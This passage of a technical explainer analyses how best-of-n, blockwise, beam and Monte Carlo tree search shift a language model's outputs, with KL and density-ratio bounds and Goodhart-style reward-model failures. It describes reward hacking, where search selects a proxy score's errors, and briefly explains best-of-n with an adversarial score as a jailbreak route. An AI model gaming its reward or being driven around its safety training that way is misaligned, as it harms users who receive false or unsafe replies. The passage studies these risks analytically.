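Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-n returns the lower-scoring answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2^(−n). The true divergence is

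KL = ln 2 − h(2^(−n)), where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

If the original policy gives the preferred answer a probability of one half, choosing the best of n answers can at most double that probability, so the KL divergence from the original policy never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The standard formula for this divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, grows without limit and reaches 10 nats at 60,000 draws.

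The discrepancy comes from movement inside the segments. As n grows, the winning point shifts towards the right-hand end of whichever segment it lands in, and the formula includes that shift. But every point in a segment stands for the same answer, so the shift doesn't change what a customer would see. The gap between the formula and the true KL is exactly the sum of these internal shifts, weighted by how often the search returns each answer. For two jacket drafts, the formula gives 0.19 nats and the true value is 0.14.

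These shifts are negligible when the n draws seldom repeat an answer. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a base probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If δ is one in a million, this bound is about 0.0005 nats for n = 16 but about 2 nats for n = 1,000, which is too large to guarantee that the formula is close. Long replies usually satisfy the condition for ordinary values of n, but short factual ones may not. When they tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was too high even at about 20 draws.

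If the top-scoring answer has base probability ε, the true KL eventually levels off at ln(1/ε), but it can also level off earlier and then rise again. In another of the paper's examples, the top-scoring of five answers has probability 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. With a few dozen draws, the search nearly always returns the second-best answer, and KL settles near ln 4, or 1.4 nats. KL climbs towards 9.2 nats once n reaches the tens of thousands and the search starts returning the rare answer. An engineer who stopped testing at n = 100 could wrongly conclude that further draws make no difference.

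The correction also affects published comparisons between search and training. Curves that plot reward against the formula overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the original policy. Beirami and colleagues point out that these curves therefore understate the reward best-of-n earns for a given divergence.

### No answer becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n can return an answer y only if at least one of the n draws is y. Each draw is y with probability b(y), so the chance that at least one of them is y cannot exceed n times b(y). Therefore

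s(y) ≤ n × b(y).

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches the same bound by comparing best-of-n with a rule that returns one of the n draws at random.

This proof does not depend on the score, so it holds for any rule that returns one of n draws, even one that an attacker designed. It also covers a whole type of failure as well as a single answer. The factor cannot be smaller in general, because a very rare answer with the highest score becomes almost exactly n times as likely.

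A limit on KL alone gives much weaker protection against rare failures than a limit on n in best-of-n. In the address example, one base reply in a thousand discloses an address. A policy within 1.84 nats of the base policy could disclose an address in up to 36% of replies. Best-of-16 also stays within 1.84 nats, but it can disclose an address in at most 1.6% of replies.

Best-of-n can't return an answer that the base policy never produces, however large n is, but search that enumerates actions can. Suppose the shop's model can also choose among 20 actions in the billing system, and the base policy chooses "refund every order this year" once in a million times. A planner that scores all 20 actions will choose that refund every time if it has the top score, which is a millionfold increase after 20 evaluations. Best-of-20 also makes 20 evaluations, but it chooses the refund at most 20 times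 in a million.

The same restriction limits what search can improve. Sriraman and Block prove that if the good answers have a total base probability of 1/M, a sampling method needs on the order of M draws to find one reliably. If that probability is one in a thousand, 16 draws miss every good answer 98% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one takes almost 3,000 draws. A better selection rule cannot reduce the number of draws needed. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that can only sample from the base policy and look up each sample's score and probability. They show that the performance of any such algorithm depends on coverage, which is how much probability the base policy already gives to a better policy's answers.

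Conversely, n draws are enough to imitate any known policy whose density ratio stays well below n. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) describes rejection sampling, which accepts each draw with probability equal to its density ratio divided by an upper limit M, and so accepts one draw in M on average. In the analysis that Sriraman and Block use, running out of draws causes a total variation error of at most ½e^(−n/M). For M = 16, 64 draws keep this error below 0.01. Unlike best-of-n, which needs only a ranking of the answers, rejection sampling needs each answer's density ratio.

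### Bounds for other measures of distance

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, bounds several other divergences in terms of n.

| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(search ‖ base) | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 0.64 | 1.84 | 5.9 |
| KL(base ‖ search) | n − 1 − ln n | 1.6 | 12.2 | 992 |
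| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 1.3 | 7.3 | 499 |
| Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)²/(n + 1) | 0.40 | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| Rényi, order α (values for α = 2) | ln(n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1))/(α − 1) | 0.83 | 2.1 | 6.2 |

Chi-squared divergence is the base policy's average of (ratio − 1)², and the Hellinger measure is its average of (1 − √ratio)², where the ratio is an answer's probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under the base policy. Rényi divergence gives more weight to large ratios as its order α rises. It equals the KL divergence at α = 1, and its bound approaches ln n as α grows without limit, because choosing the best of n answers can multiply an answer's probability by at most n.

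The KL figures can understate how much best-of-n changes the base policy. At n = 16, KL is under 2 nats, but total variation can reach 0.78, which means the base and best-of-n policies share only 22% of their probability. The reverse KL grows almost in proportion to n because the base policy often produces low-scoring answers that best-of-n rarely returns. Every entry is still finite, which rollout does not guarantee.

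Mroueh's proof starts from n exponential random variables, for which the KL divergence between the distribution of the largest and that of a single one is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. One mapping turns these variables into rewards, and another turns rewards into answers. By the data processing inequality, applying the same mapping to two distributions can never increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between the best-of-n answer and a single answer is at most this value. The proof also holds for continuous outputs, such as images, and when several outputs share a score. The formula is exact when no two outputs share a score and the rewards have a continuous distribution without gaps.

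### The most proxy reward for a given divergence

Best-of-n has a natural competitor, the exponentially tilted distribution

q(y) = b(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where r is the proxy reward, β sets the strength of the tilt, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other policy earns as much mean proxy reward at the same KL divergence from the base policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* includes a short proof. For any policy s, substituting the definition of q gives

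mean reward − KL(s ‖ b)/β = (ln Z)/β − KL(s ‖ q)/β.

The first term on the right does not depend on s, and the last divergence is zero only when s equals q. The tilted policy q therefore maximizes the left-hand side, so any other policy with the same KL from b has a lower mean reward.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is meant to reach this policy, but the policy is hard to sample from at inference time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* explains that choosing even the next word would require adding up the tilted weights of every possible continuation.

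How close best-of-n comes to the tilted policy depends on the distribution of rewards. Best-of-n's density ratio is proportional to F(y)^(n−1), while the tilted policy's is proportional to e^(βr(y)). With continuous rewards, Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the two policies coincide only if the reward has a maximum and the distance below that maximum follows an exponential distribution. The table shows how much the gap can vary in a few other calculated cases, with each row comparing the two policies at the same KL.

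| Proxy rewards under the base policy | Draws | KL | Base mean | Best-of-n mean | Tilted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.50 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 16 | 1.84 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Jacket replies | 2 | 0.14 | 1.70 | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| Three answers, one far better | 4 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The uniform case matters because win rate is an answer's average position on the line from 0 to 1, and those positions are uniformly distributed under the base policy. At the same win rate, best-of-n uses at most about 0.023 nats more than the tilted policy, and the excess is largest at n = 3. Beirami and colleagues likewise find that the two trade-off curves are almost identical, although the policies can differ considerably.

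The last row comes from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). Its three answers have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-four achieves only two thirds of the available gain because it uses only the ranks of the rewards, so much of its divergence comes from favouring a middle answer that is barely better than the worst. In the paper's plot, best-of-n approaches the optimum only at about 50 draws. Soft best-of-n chooses among the draws at random with a preference for high scores, and Best-of-Poisson randomizes the number of draws. Both can come closer to the tilted policy than best-of-n does.

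General theorems about the gap are less informative for practical values of n. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two policies become alike as answers grow longer, provided that n grows exponentially with length. The result assumes that words are independent and that each adds its own reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar allow each word to depend on earlier ones and show that the gap per word goes to zero. But at a budget of 0.1 nats per word, a 200-word answer would need about 485 million (e²⁰) draws.

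When rewards lie between −R and R, Mroueh bounds the gap for finite n by √(2π) × βR × (e^(2βR) − 1)/√n, where β is chosen so that the tilted policy's KL is ln n. The tilted policy can reach that KL only if e^(2βR) is at least n, so the bound grows with n and does not establish that the gap is small.

KL does not measure how many draws a method needs. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a rule that keeps drawing until an answer passes a threshold. If a fraction w of base answers pass, the rule needs 1/w draws on average, has a KL of ln(1/w) and wins 1 − w/2 of comparisons with base answers. It can match best-of-16's win rate of 94.1% with an average of only 8.5 draws, but its KL is then 2.14 nats instead of 1.84.

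The tilted policy is efficient only at raising proxy reward. In the jacket example, it makes the false promise 40% of the time and has a mean true reward of 0.91, while best-of-two at the same KL makes the promise 36% of the time and has a mean true reward of 1.03. The tilted policy also has no fixed cap on the density ratio when rewards are unbounded. With normal rewards, about 3 base answers in 100,000 score at least four standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 raises this to 5 in 10,000, and the tilted policy with the same KL raises it to nearly 2 in 100. If such extreme scores are usually errors, best-of-n is much safer.

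### What a small divergence leaves open

With continuous rewards, choosing the best of 16 answers with a reward model that ranked every answer backwards would give the same KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the original policy, and the same 94.1% win rate by that model's own ranking.

A harmful change in behaviour can also produce only a small KL divergence, as it did with the disclosed addresses. Choosing the best of sixteen answers can raise the share of answers with a flaw from 1% to 15%.

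Sriraman and Block use the reward model's error rate to bound how far the true win rate can fall below the proxy win rate. Suppose the reward model picks the wrong winner in 1% of pairs of base answers. Search can multiply the probability of any answer by up to n, so the true win rate can be at most n percentage points below the proxy win rate. For best-of-16, a proxy win rate of 94% therefore guarantees a true win rate of at least 78%. With 100 draws, the bound guarantees nothing because it allows a gap of 100 percentage points.

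Beirami and colleagues suggest that their KL bound could help risk-management teams keep a deployed model close to a reference model they consider safe. They also note that best-of-n with an adversarial reward is an effective way to jailbreak a model, or get around its safety training. If one in a thousand of the base model's answers is harmful and an attacker's score ranks harmful answers first, choosing the best of 1,000 answers returns a harmful one 63% of the time.

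## How divergence builds up in step-by-step and tree search

Choosing the best of n complete answers can make any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the learned policy. A search that chooses the best of n options at every step can multiply an answer's likelihood by up to n each time, so a small number of samples can move behaviour much further from the policy.

Suppose the shop's replies are 20 sentences long and the base policy exaggerates in half of its sentences, independently of one another. A process reward model gives exaggerated sentences higher scores. The program drafts four versions of each sentence, keeps the one with the highest score and moves on to the next. It keeps a plain sentence only when all four versions are plain, so it exaggerates in 15 sentences out of 16. The base policy exaggerates in all 20 sentences about once in a million replies, while this search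 does so in 27% of replies. If the program had instead used the same 80 sampled sentences to write four complete replies and sent the one with the highest score, it would have sent a fully exaggerated reply at most four times in a million.

### Adding up the steps

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the text before it. The log ratio between two policies is therefore a sum over steps, which gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

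KL(s ‖ b) = E[sum over t of KL(s ‖ b at step t, given the text so far)],

where the average runs over the texts that the search policy writes. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) applies this to a decoder that discards some tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step and keeps the base policy's proportions among the rest. If the remaining tokens have total base probability Z, the step adds −ln Z nats. Discarding a tenth of the probability adds only 0.105 nats, but doing so at each of 300 tokens adds up to 32 nats.

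When the program chooses the best of n fresh samples at each of H steps, every term in the sum is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. The total is at most

H × (ln n − (n − 1)/n),

and the density ratio is at most n^H. With n = 4 and H = 20, these limits are 12.7 nats and 1.1 trillion, from 80 sampled steps. For complete answers, the formula reaches 12.7 nats only at about 914,000 answers, or 18 million steps.

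The exaggeration example shows what the extra divergence buys. Let the score of a complete reply be its number of exaggerated sentences.

| Method | Sentences sampled | Mean exaggerated sentences | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Best of 4 replies | 80 | 12.3 | 0.62 nats |
| Best of 4 at each sentence | 80 | 18.75 | 9.2 nats |
| Best of 60,000 replies | 1,200,000 | about 18.75 | 9.6 nats |

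The last two methods reach the same score at nearly the same divergence, but one samples 15,000 times as many sentences as the other. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* explains why in a simplified model where steps are independent and the total score is the sum of the step scores. Exponentially tilting each step gives exactly the same distribution as tilting the whole sequence, because the exponential of a sum is a product. In that model, step-by-step selection needs fewer samples but gives no better trade-off between score and KL. Language models satisfy neither assumption, but Beirami and colleagues report that selecting block by block generally reaches a similar trade-off with an n about ten times smaller.

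### Failures that take one step and failures that take many

How much of the n^H factor applies to a rare failure depends on how many unlikely steps the failure needs. Suppose a reply of about 20 sentences discloses an address if any one sentence contains it, and each sentence does so with probability 1 in 20,000, whatever came before. About one base reply in a thousand discloses an address. Best-of-four at each sentence raises this to at most four in a thousand, and best-of-four on complete replies has the same limit.

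A persuasive but misleading argument might need five particular sentences, each with a base probability of one in ten. The base policy produces the whole argument once in 100,000 replies. If the score favours each of the five sentences, best-of-four selects each with probability 0.34 and produces the argument about once in 208 replies, 480 times as often. Step-by-step search therefore amplifies patterns that build up over a long text much more than it amplifies isolated slips. An isolated slip can also become more than n times as likely if earlier sentences raise its probability, because search may favour those sentences too.

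### Selecting block by block

Beirami and colleagues prove the general bound for blockwise best-of-n, which samples n continuations of B tokens each, keeps the best, and repeats until the answer ends. If |y| is the length of an answer, then

KL(s ‖ b) ≤ E[⌈|y|/B⌉] × (ln n − (n − 1)/n),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof separates the first block from the rest of the answer, applies the best-of-n bound to that block, and then repeats the argument on what remains. It never uses the source of the scores for partial answers, so the bound holds for a bad process reward model as well as a good one. The average length is that of the search policy's answers, so a score that favours long answers also raises the limit.

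For 300-token replies and n = 4, every row below samples 1,200 tokens.

| Block length | Number of choices | KL bound | Density-ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens (whole reply) | 1 | 0.64 nats | 4 |
| 50 tokens | 6 | 3.8 nats | 4,096 |
| 16 tokens | 19 | 12.1 nats | 275 billion |
| 1 token | 300 | 191 nats | about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ |

The last row greatly overstates the usual divergence. Language models often put nearly all their probability on one next token, so four samples tend to be identical. If the base policy gives one token 99% probability and the only alternative scores higher, best-of-four adds just 0.025 nats, a twenty-fifth of the bound for that step. Samples of longer blocks are seldom identical, so the formula is more accurate for them.

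*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the bound to a real model that chooses among 16-token blocks. The bound rises from 2.9 nats with two candidates per block to 9.4 with four, 18.1 with eight and 27.7 with sixteen. These figures imply replies of about 15 blocks. Choosing among sixteen complete replies would give a bound of 1.84 nats. Over the same range, the lowest of the rewards the method balances rises from 0.68 to 0.95, 1.13 and 1.27, so each doubling of candidates adds less reward and raises the bound by more than the one before. The paper reports bounds here because it found no straightforward way to measure the true divergence of blockwise methods.

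Some decoders tilt the distribution over all possible next tokens instead of choosing among samples. They multiply each token's probability by exp(V/λ), where V is the token's estimated value, and then renormalize. For answers of at most T tokens and rewards bounded by B, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves that the KL divergence is at most TB/λ nats, which again grows linearly with length. This limit is loose when B/λ is small. If the estimated values span a range of at most B, a formula in *When All Rollouts Fail* for how fast KL grows with the strength of a tilt implies a limit of (B/λ)²/8 nats per token. With B/λ = 0.5 and 300 tokens, the two limits are 150 nats and 9.4 nats.

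### What still holds for beam search

Beam search compares partial answers with one another, so whether it keeps a step depends on the other branches and on later scores. This means the best-of-n formula can fail when applied to individual steps. Suppose a program samples two first sentences, samples two continuations of each, and returns the best of the four texts. If the score depends only on the second sentence, the program has chosen the best of four second sentences, which gives a divergence of 0.64 nats when no two sentences tie. Applying the formula to two separate choices between two options and adding the results would give at most 0.39 nats.

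A weaker limit survives, and it follows from a union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Imagine that the program draws m continuations of every partial answer before the search starts, down to H steps. The full tree has m^H complete branches, and the search uncovers only some of them. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, use such a tree, drawn in advance, in their proofs. Each branch on its own is an ordinary draw from the base policy, so the probability that any of them equals a given answer y is at most m^H × b(y). Search can only return an answer that is in the tree. Therefore

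s(y) ≤ m^H × b(y), and KL(s ‖ b) ≤ H ln m.

With m = 4 and H = 20, the KL limit is 27.7 nats. It does not depend on the beam width or the scoring rule. A wider beam makes the program more likely to find the highest-scoring branch, but the set of possible branches stays the same. In this example, a beam of width four samples 308 steps. The argument also covers other tree searches that sample at most m continuations of each partial answer, but not those that list candidate tokens without sampling them.

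He and colleagues also study a filter that makes the limit independent of the number of samples. The program keeps a token only if it makes up at least a fraction f of the samples drawn at that point. On average, a token's share of the samples equals its base probability, so by Markov's inequality that share reaches f with probability at most 1/f times the base probability. With f = 0.25 and a thousand samples, search can make each step at most four times as likely, compared with up to a thousand times without the filter.

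Their analysis also shows why multiplying small factors is useful. Suppose the best answer has 20 tokens and the base policy gives each a probability of one half. Best-of-n needs about a million complete answers to find it. The number of samples that filtered beam search needs at each step depends on the least likely token, which here has probability one half, and grows only polynomially with length. The method ranks partial answers by the base policy's own probabilities and uses a reward model only for the final choice, so the base policy must favour the start of the best answer over every competing start by some margin. If the best answer has probability 1/8 and a wrong one has 7/8, a beam of width one discards the best answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

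More samples cannot remove errors in the final score either. The bound on lost reward contains the term 2√(C × E), where C is one divided by the base probability of the best answer and E is the reward model's mean squared error on base answers. With E = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, this term reaches 1, the largest possible loss, when C is 25, so the bound guarantees nothing from that point on. A best answer of just five tokens, each with base probability one half, has C = 32. He et al. construct hard cases in which the loss does grow in proportion to this term.

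### How Monte Carlo tree search uses a learned policy

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes how Monte Carlo tree search works in programs like AlphaZero. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the action with the highest selection score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. A network estimates that position's value and gives base probabilities for its actions. The program then adds the position to the tree and updates the averages along the path to it.

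The selection score of an action a is

Q(a) + c × b(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

The search value Q(a) is the average result of simulations that took a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, or visits, and N is the total number of simulations from that position. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for actions that the base policy favours and for those with few visits. When the budget runs out, each action's share of the visits becomes its probability under the search policy.

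In Frankston and Howard's smallest example, one slot machine pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and both pay −1 otherwise. The base policy gives them equal probability. The search never stops visiting the worse machine, but that machine's share of visits falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations. With c = 1, the formula in the next section gives a share of about 8% after 200 simulations and 0.9% after 20,000.

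Unlike the rollout in the earlier theory, the tree search also changes the choices made after the first move. In another of their examples, going left gives a reward of 1, and going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. Under a base policy that picks either option with equal probability, going right is worth −0.5, so one-step rollout goes left. Their tree search improves the second choice first, which raises its estimate for going right to 1.98, and then goes right with probability 0.984.

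### Visit counts as a penalized optimum

The selection rule began as a hand-made heuristic. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that it approximately solves a standard problem: maximize value while paying a penalty for leaving the base policy. Let |A| be the number of actions, and count one extra visit for each to avoid dividing by zero. The share of visits is then v(a) = (1 + n(a))/(|A| + N). Substituting this into the selection score gives

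Q(a) + λ_N × b(a)/v(a), with λ_N = c√N/(|A| + N).

Grill and colleagues prove that the action with the highest score is the one for which an extra visit most quickly increases

(sum over a of v(a) × Q(a)) − λ_N × KL(b ‖ v).

They also prove that this action's share of visits is never above its share in the policy y that maximizes the expression. Each new visit therefore goes to an action whose visit share is at or below its share in y. If the maximizer stayed fixed during the search, no visit share would differ from it by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With 30 actions, that limit is 0.36 after 50 simulations and 0.035 after 800. In a real search the values keep changing, so the visits track a maximizer that changes too.

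The maximizer has the form

y(a) = λ_N × b(a)/(u − Q(a)),

where u is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard point out that this policy makes every action's selection score equal to u. They write the penalty weight as c/√N, which is almost the same once N is much larger than the number of actions.

The penalty is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the base policy's actions. It becomes large when search rarely takes an action that the base policy often takes, and it gives little weight to a rare action that search has made common.

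### How far the penalty lets the search move

The penalty limits divergence because the maximizer must do at least as well as the base policy, which pays no penalty. So

(sum of y(a)Q(a)) − λ_N × KL(b ‖ y) ≥ sum of b(a)Q(a).

The two average values cannot differ by more than R, the gap between the highest and lowest search values at that position. Rearranging gives

KL(b ‖ y) ≤ R/λ_N.

Suppose c = 1.25, there are 30 actions, and R = 0.2. AlphaZero-style programs rescale values using the highest and lowest values in the tree, so an R of 0.2 is a fifth of that range.

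| Simulations | λ_N | R/λ_N | Reverse KL if one action is best and the base policy is uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.110 | 1.8 nats | 0.52 nats |
| 800 | 0.043 | 4.7 nats | 1.40 nats |
| 80,000 | 0.0044 | 45 nats | 3.6 nats |

The last column assumes that the best action has a value of 0.2 and the other 29 have a value of 0. Its figures are well below the bound because, as Grill and colleagues also show, u is at most λ_N above the highest search value. No action's probability can therefore fall by more than a factor of 1 + R/λ_N, so the reverse KL is at most ln(1 + R/λ_N). This limit is 1.0 nats for 50 simulations, 1.7 for 800 and 3.8 for 80,000.

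Once N exceeds the number of actions, the penalty weight λ_N shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The base policy therefore has less influence as N grows, and with enough simulations the maximizer puts almost all its probability on the action with the highest search value. A fixed penalty weight, as in some search anchored to human play, would continue to limit divergence from the base policy.

All these bounds apply to the exact maximizer at a single decision. Visit shares only approximate that maximizer, and a program that always plays the most-visited action has an infinite reverse KL from any base policy that sometimes plays another. The chain rule again gives the divergence over a whole game, but the average is now taken over games that the base policy would play. For forty decisions with 800 simulations each, the total reverse KL is at most 188 nats under the first bound and 70 under the second.

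Other selection rules have other penalties. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, restates the finding that UCT, an older rule, corresponds to the Hellinger measure when UCT is extended to include a learned policy. The same argument limits that measure to R divided by its penalty weight. Because the measure never exceeds 2, this limit adds no constraint when the weight is below R/2. Weichart also derives rules that weaken part of the penalty for actions whose results vary little, so search can move away from the base policy sooner for those actions.

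### Rare actions in tree search

Limiting reverse KL does not limit the density ratio. A penalty on KL(y ‖ b), the usual direction, instead produces the exponentially tilted policy with strength 1/λ. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) say in *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* that modern variants of tree search return a policy of this form. The tilt multiplies any probability by at most e^(R/λ), which is 109 for the 800-simulation values above. The table compares the two penalties at the same weight when one action has a search value of 0.2 and all others have 0.

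| Base probability of the best action | Simulations | Its probability with the reverse-KL penalty | Its probability with the exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 50 | 49% | 17% |
| 1 in 30 | 800 | 80% | 79% |
| 1 in a million | 50 | 45% | 0.0006% |
| 1 in a million | 800 | 79% | 0.011% |

With the reverse-KL penalty, an action the base policy takes one time in a million can become the usual choice at a reverse KL of about 1.5 nats. The KL in the standard direction is then about 10 nats.

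A real search with 800 simulations would probably never reach that outcome, because it would have to try the action first. Suppose an untried action starts with a value no higher than any other action's. To have the highest selection score, it needs a base probability of at least b(a′)/(1 + n(a′)) for every action a′. Summing these conditions over all actions gives a minimum base probability of 1/(|A| + N). With 30 actions and 800 simulations, the search cannot try any action with a base probability below 1/830, so the visit shares cannot make any action more than 830 times as likely. This limit fails if untried actions start at zero and every action tried so far has a negative value, because the search will then try even the most improbable action early.

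Oren and colleagues study another search that advances a fixed number of simulated paths, called particles, together and repeatedly copies the promising ones. Eventually all the particles can descend from one first action, and the search then gives that action a probability of 1. The particles' first actions are drawn from the base policy, so a union bound still applies, and P particles can make a first action at most P times as likely as under the base policy.

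### What limits each method

| Method | What limits divergence | Largest density ratio | KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n complete answers | Number of samples | n | ln n − (n − 1)/n |
| Best of n at each of H steps | Samples and steps | n^H | H(ln n − (n − 1)/n) |
| Beam search with m sampled continuations | Samples and steps | m^H | H ln m |
| AlphaZero-style search, exact maximizer at one decision | Simulation budget | No fixed cap | Reverse KL at most R/λ_N |
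| Taking the best action from a full list | Nothing | Infinite | Infinite |

In long tasks, the number of steps affects the limit on divergence more than the number of candidates per step. Best-of-16 at each of 20 steps allows up to 36.7 nats of divergence. Doubling the candidates to 32 raises this to 49.9 nats, while doubling the steps to 40 raises it to 73.4.

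## Why maximizing an imperfect score selects its errors

A reward model can rate almost every output correctly and still lead a search to choose bad ones. Suppose we rank each reply by the share of base replies that the shop's reward model scores lower, so ranks run from 0 to 1. Each reply's true quality equals its rank, except that the top 1% of replies are worthless because they promise refunds the shop doesn't give. On replies from the base policy, the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.94 with true quality, and it picks the better of two replies 98% of the time.

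Best-of-n returns a reply of rank u with density n u^(n−1). The worthless replies contribute nothing, so mean true quality is the integral of u × n u^(n−1) from 0 to 0.99, which is

n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1).

| Draws n | Mean proxy rank | Chance of a worthless reply | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.6% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 99.996% | 0.00004 |

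Mean true quality peaks at 9 and 10 draws, which give exactly the same value. From 69 draws onwards, search does worse than the base policy. The reward model makes the same mistakes at every n, but search returns them more often as n grows because they have the highest scores. Mistakes in the middle of the ranking would matter far less. If the worthless replies ranked between 0.49 and 0.50 instead, best-of-ten would return one about twice in 10,000 e-mails.

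### Noise inflates the winner's score

In an auction, the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth, an effect known as the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* applies the term to best-of-n, where the winning answer's score tends to be too high for the same reason. That answer may still be better than a typical answer from the base policy, so maximizing an imperfect score does not always make answers worse.

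Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. They call the effect "regressional Goodhart". The name refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If X and Z are both normally distributed, outputs with proxy reward p have a mean true reward of

E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

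The fraction at the end is the share of any gain in proxy reward that is real. Suppose true reward and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, so that half of the gain is real. The best of 16 outputs then scores 2.50 above average on the proxy, and its true reward is 1.25 above average. With 1,000 outputs, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. Drawing more outputs widens the gap between the winner's score and its true reward, but it also raises the true reward. Even if the noise has nine times the variance of true reward, a tenth of every proxy gain is real.

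Under this model, true reward always increases with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues observed declines in true reward in their experiments, so they conclude that some other kind of error must have contributed.

A weaker guarantee holds for any error that is independent of true quality. A better output needs a smaller error in its favour to reach a given score, so selecting high scores cannot favour worse outputs over better ones on average. Best-of-n therefore has a mean true quality at least as high as the base policy's. The discussion under the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* makes the same point about selecting outputs above a threshold. A reader had objected to the word "catastrophic" for a result in which the optimizer only ends up where it started. The authors replied that this is a bad outcome for a developer who relies on optimization to align a model, because the developer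 ends up with the unaligned model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The errors in the refund example depend on quality, because they occur only among replies that would otherwise be the best. Gao and colleagues call a related problem "extremal Goodhart": optimization pushes outputs beyond the range of the reward model's training data, where its score no longer tracks true reward. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and it will keep doing so for answers that are already too long. Gao and colleagues expect errors like this to be the main cause of the declines they saw. They also describe an adversarial form, in which the policy manipulates the score, but they considered their 2022 models too weak for that.

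Independent errors can also eliminate the benefit of search if extreme errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

Suppose half of the shop's base replies are correct, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The score is the true reward plus an independent error. The table shows the share of correct replies among those that score at least t, for three error distributions.

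| Threshold t | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Exponential, P(error > x) = e^(−x) | Power law, P(error > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

To pass the threshold, a wrong reply needs an error one point larger than a correct reply needs. If errors are normally distributed, that extra point becomes less likely as the threshold rises. If they follow a power law, the extra point hardly matters at high thresholds, since an error that exceeds 99 will probably exceed 100 too. With power-law errors, a stricter threshold therefore raises the share of correct replies at first and then returns it towards 50%.

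Kwa and colleagues prove that both patterns hold generally when the error is independent of true reward. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true reward, the mean true reward of outputs scoring above the threshold returns to the base policy's mean as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true reward has no upper limit, this mean grows without limit. Selecting by a threshold resembles best-of-n when about one base output in n reaches the threshold.

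Kwa and colleagues also prove that limiting KL divergence doesn't protect against heavy-tailed scores. However small the limit and however high the chosen reward level, some policy within the limit has a mean proxy reward above that level. For the power-law errors in the table, raising the probability of an error above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds about 15 points to mean proxy reward, because those errors average 15,000. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, and 99.9% of replies come from the same mix as before. They note that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training with a KL penalty may not find them.

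To make this change, best-of-n would have to multiply a probability by a billion, which takes at least a billion draws. However, replacing the score with a bounded or light-tailed version works for KL-penalized training but doesn't help best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and compressing large scores doesn't change that order.

### Errors that depend on quality

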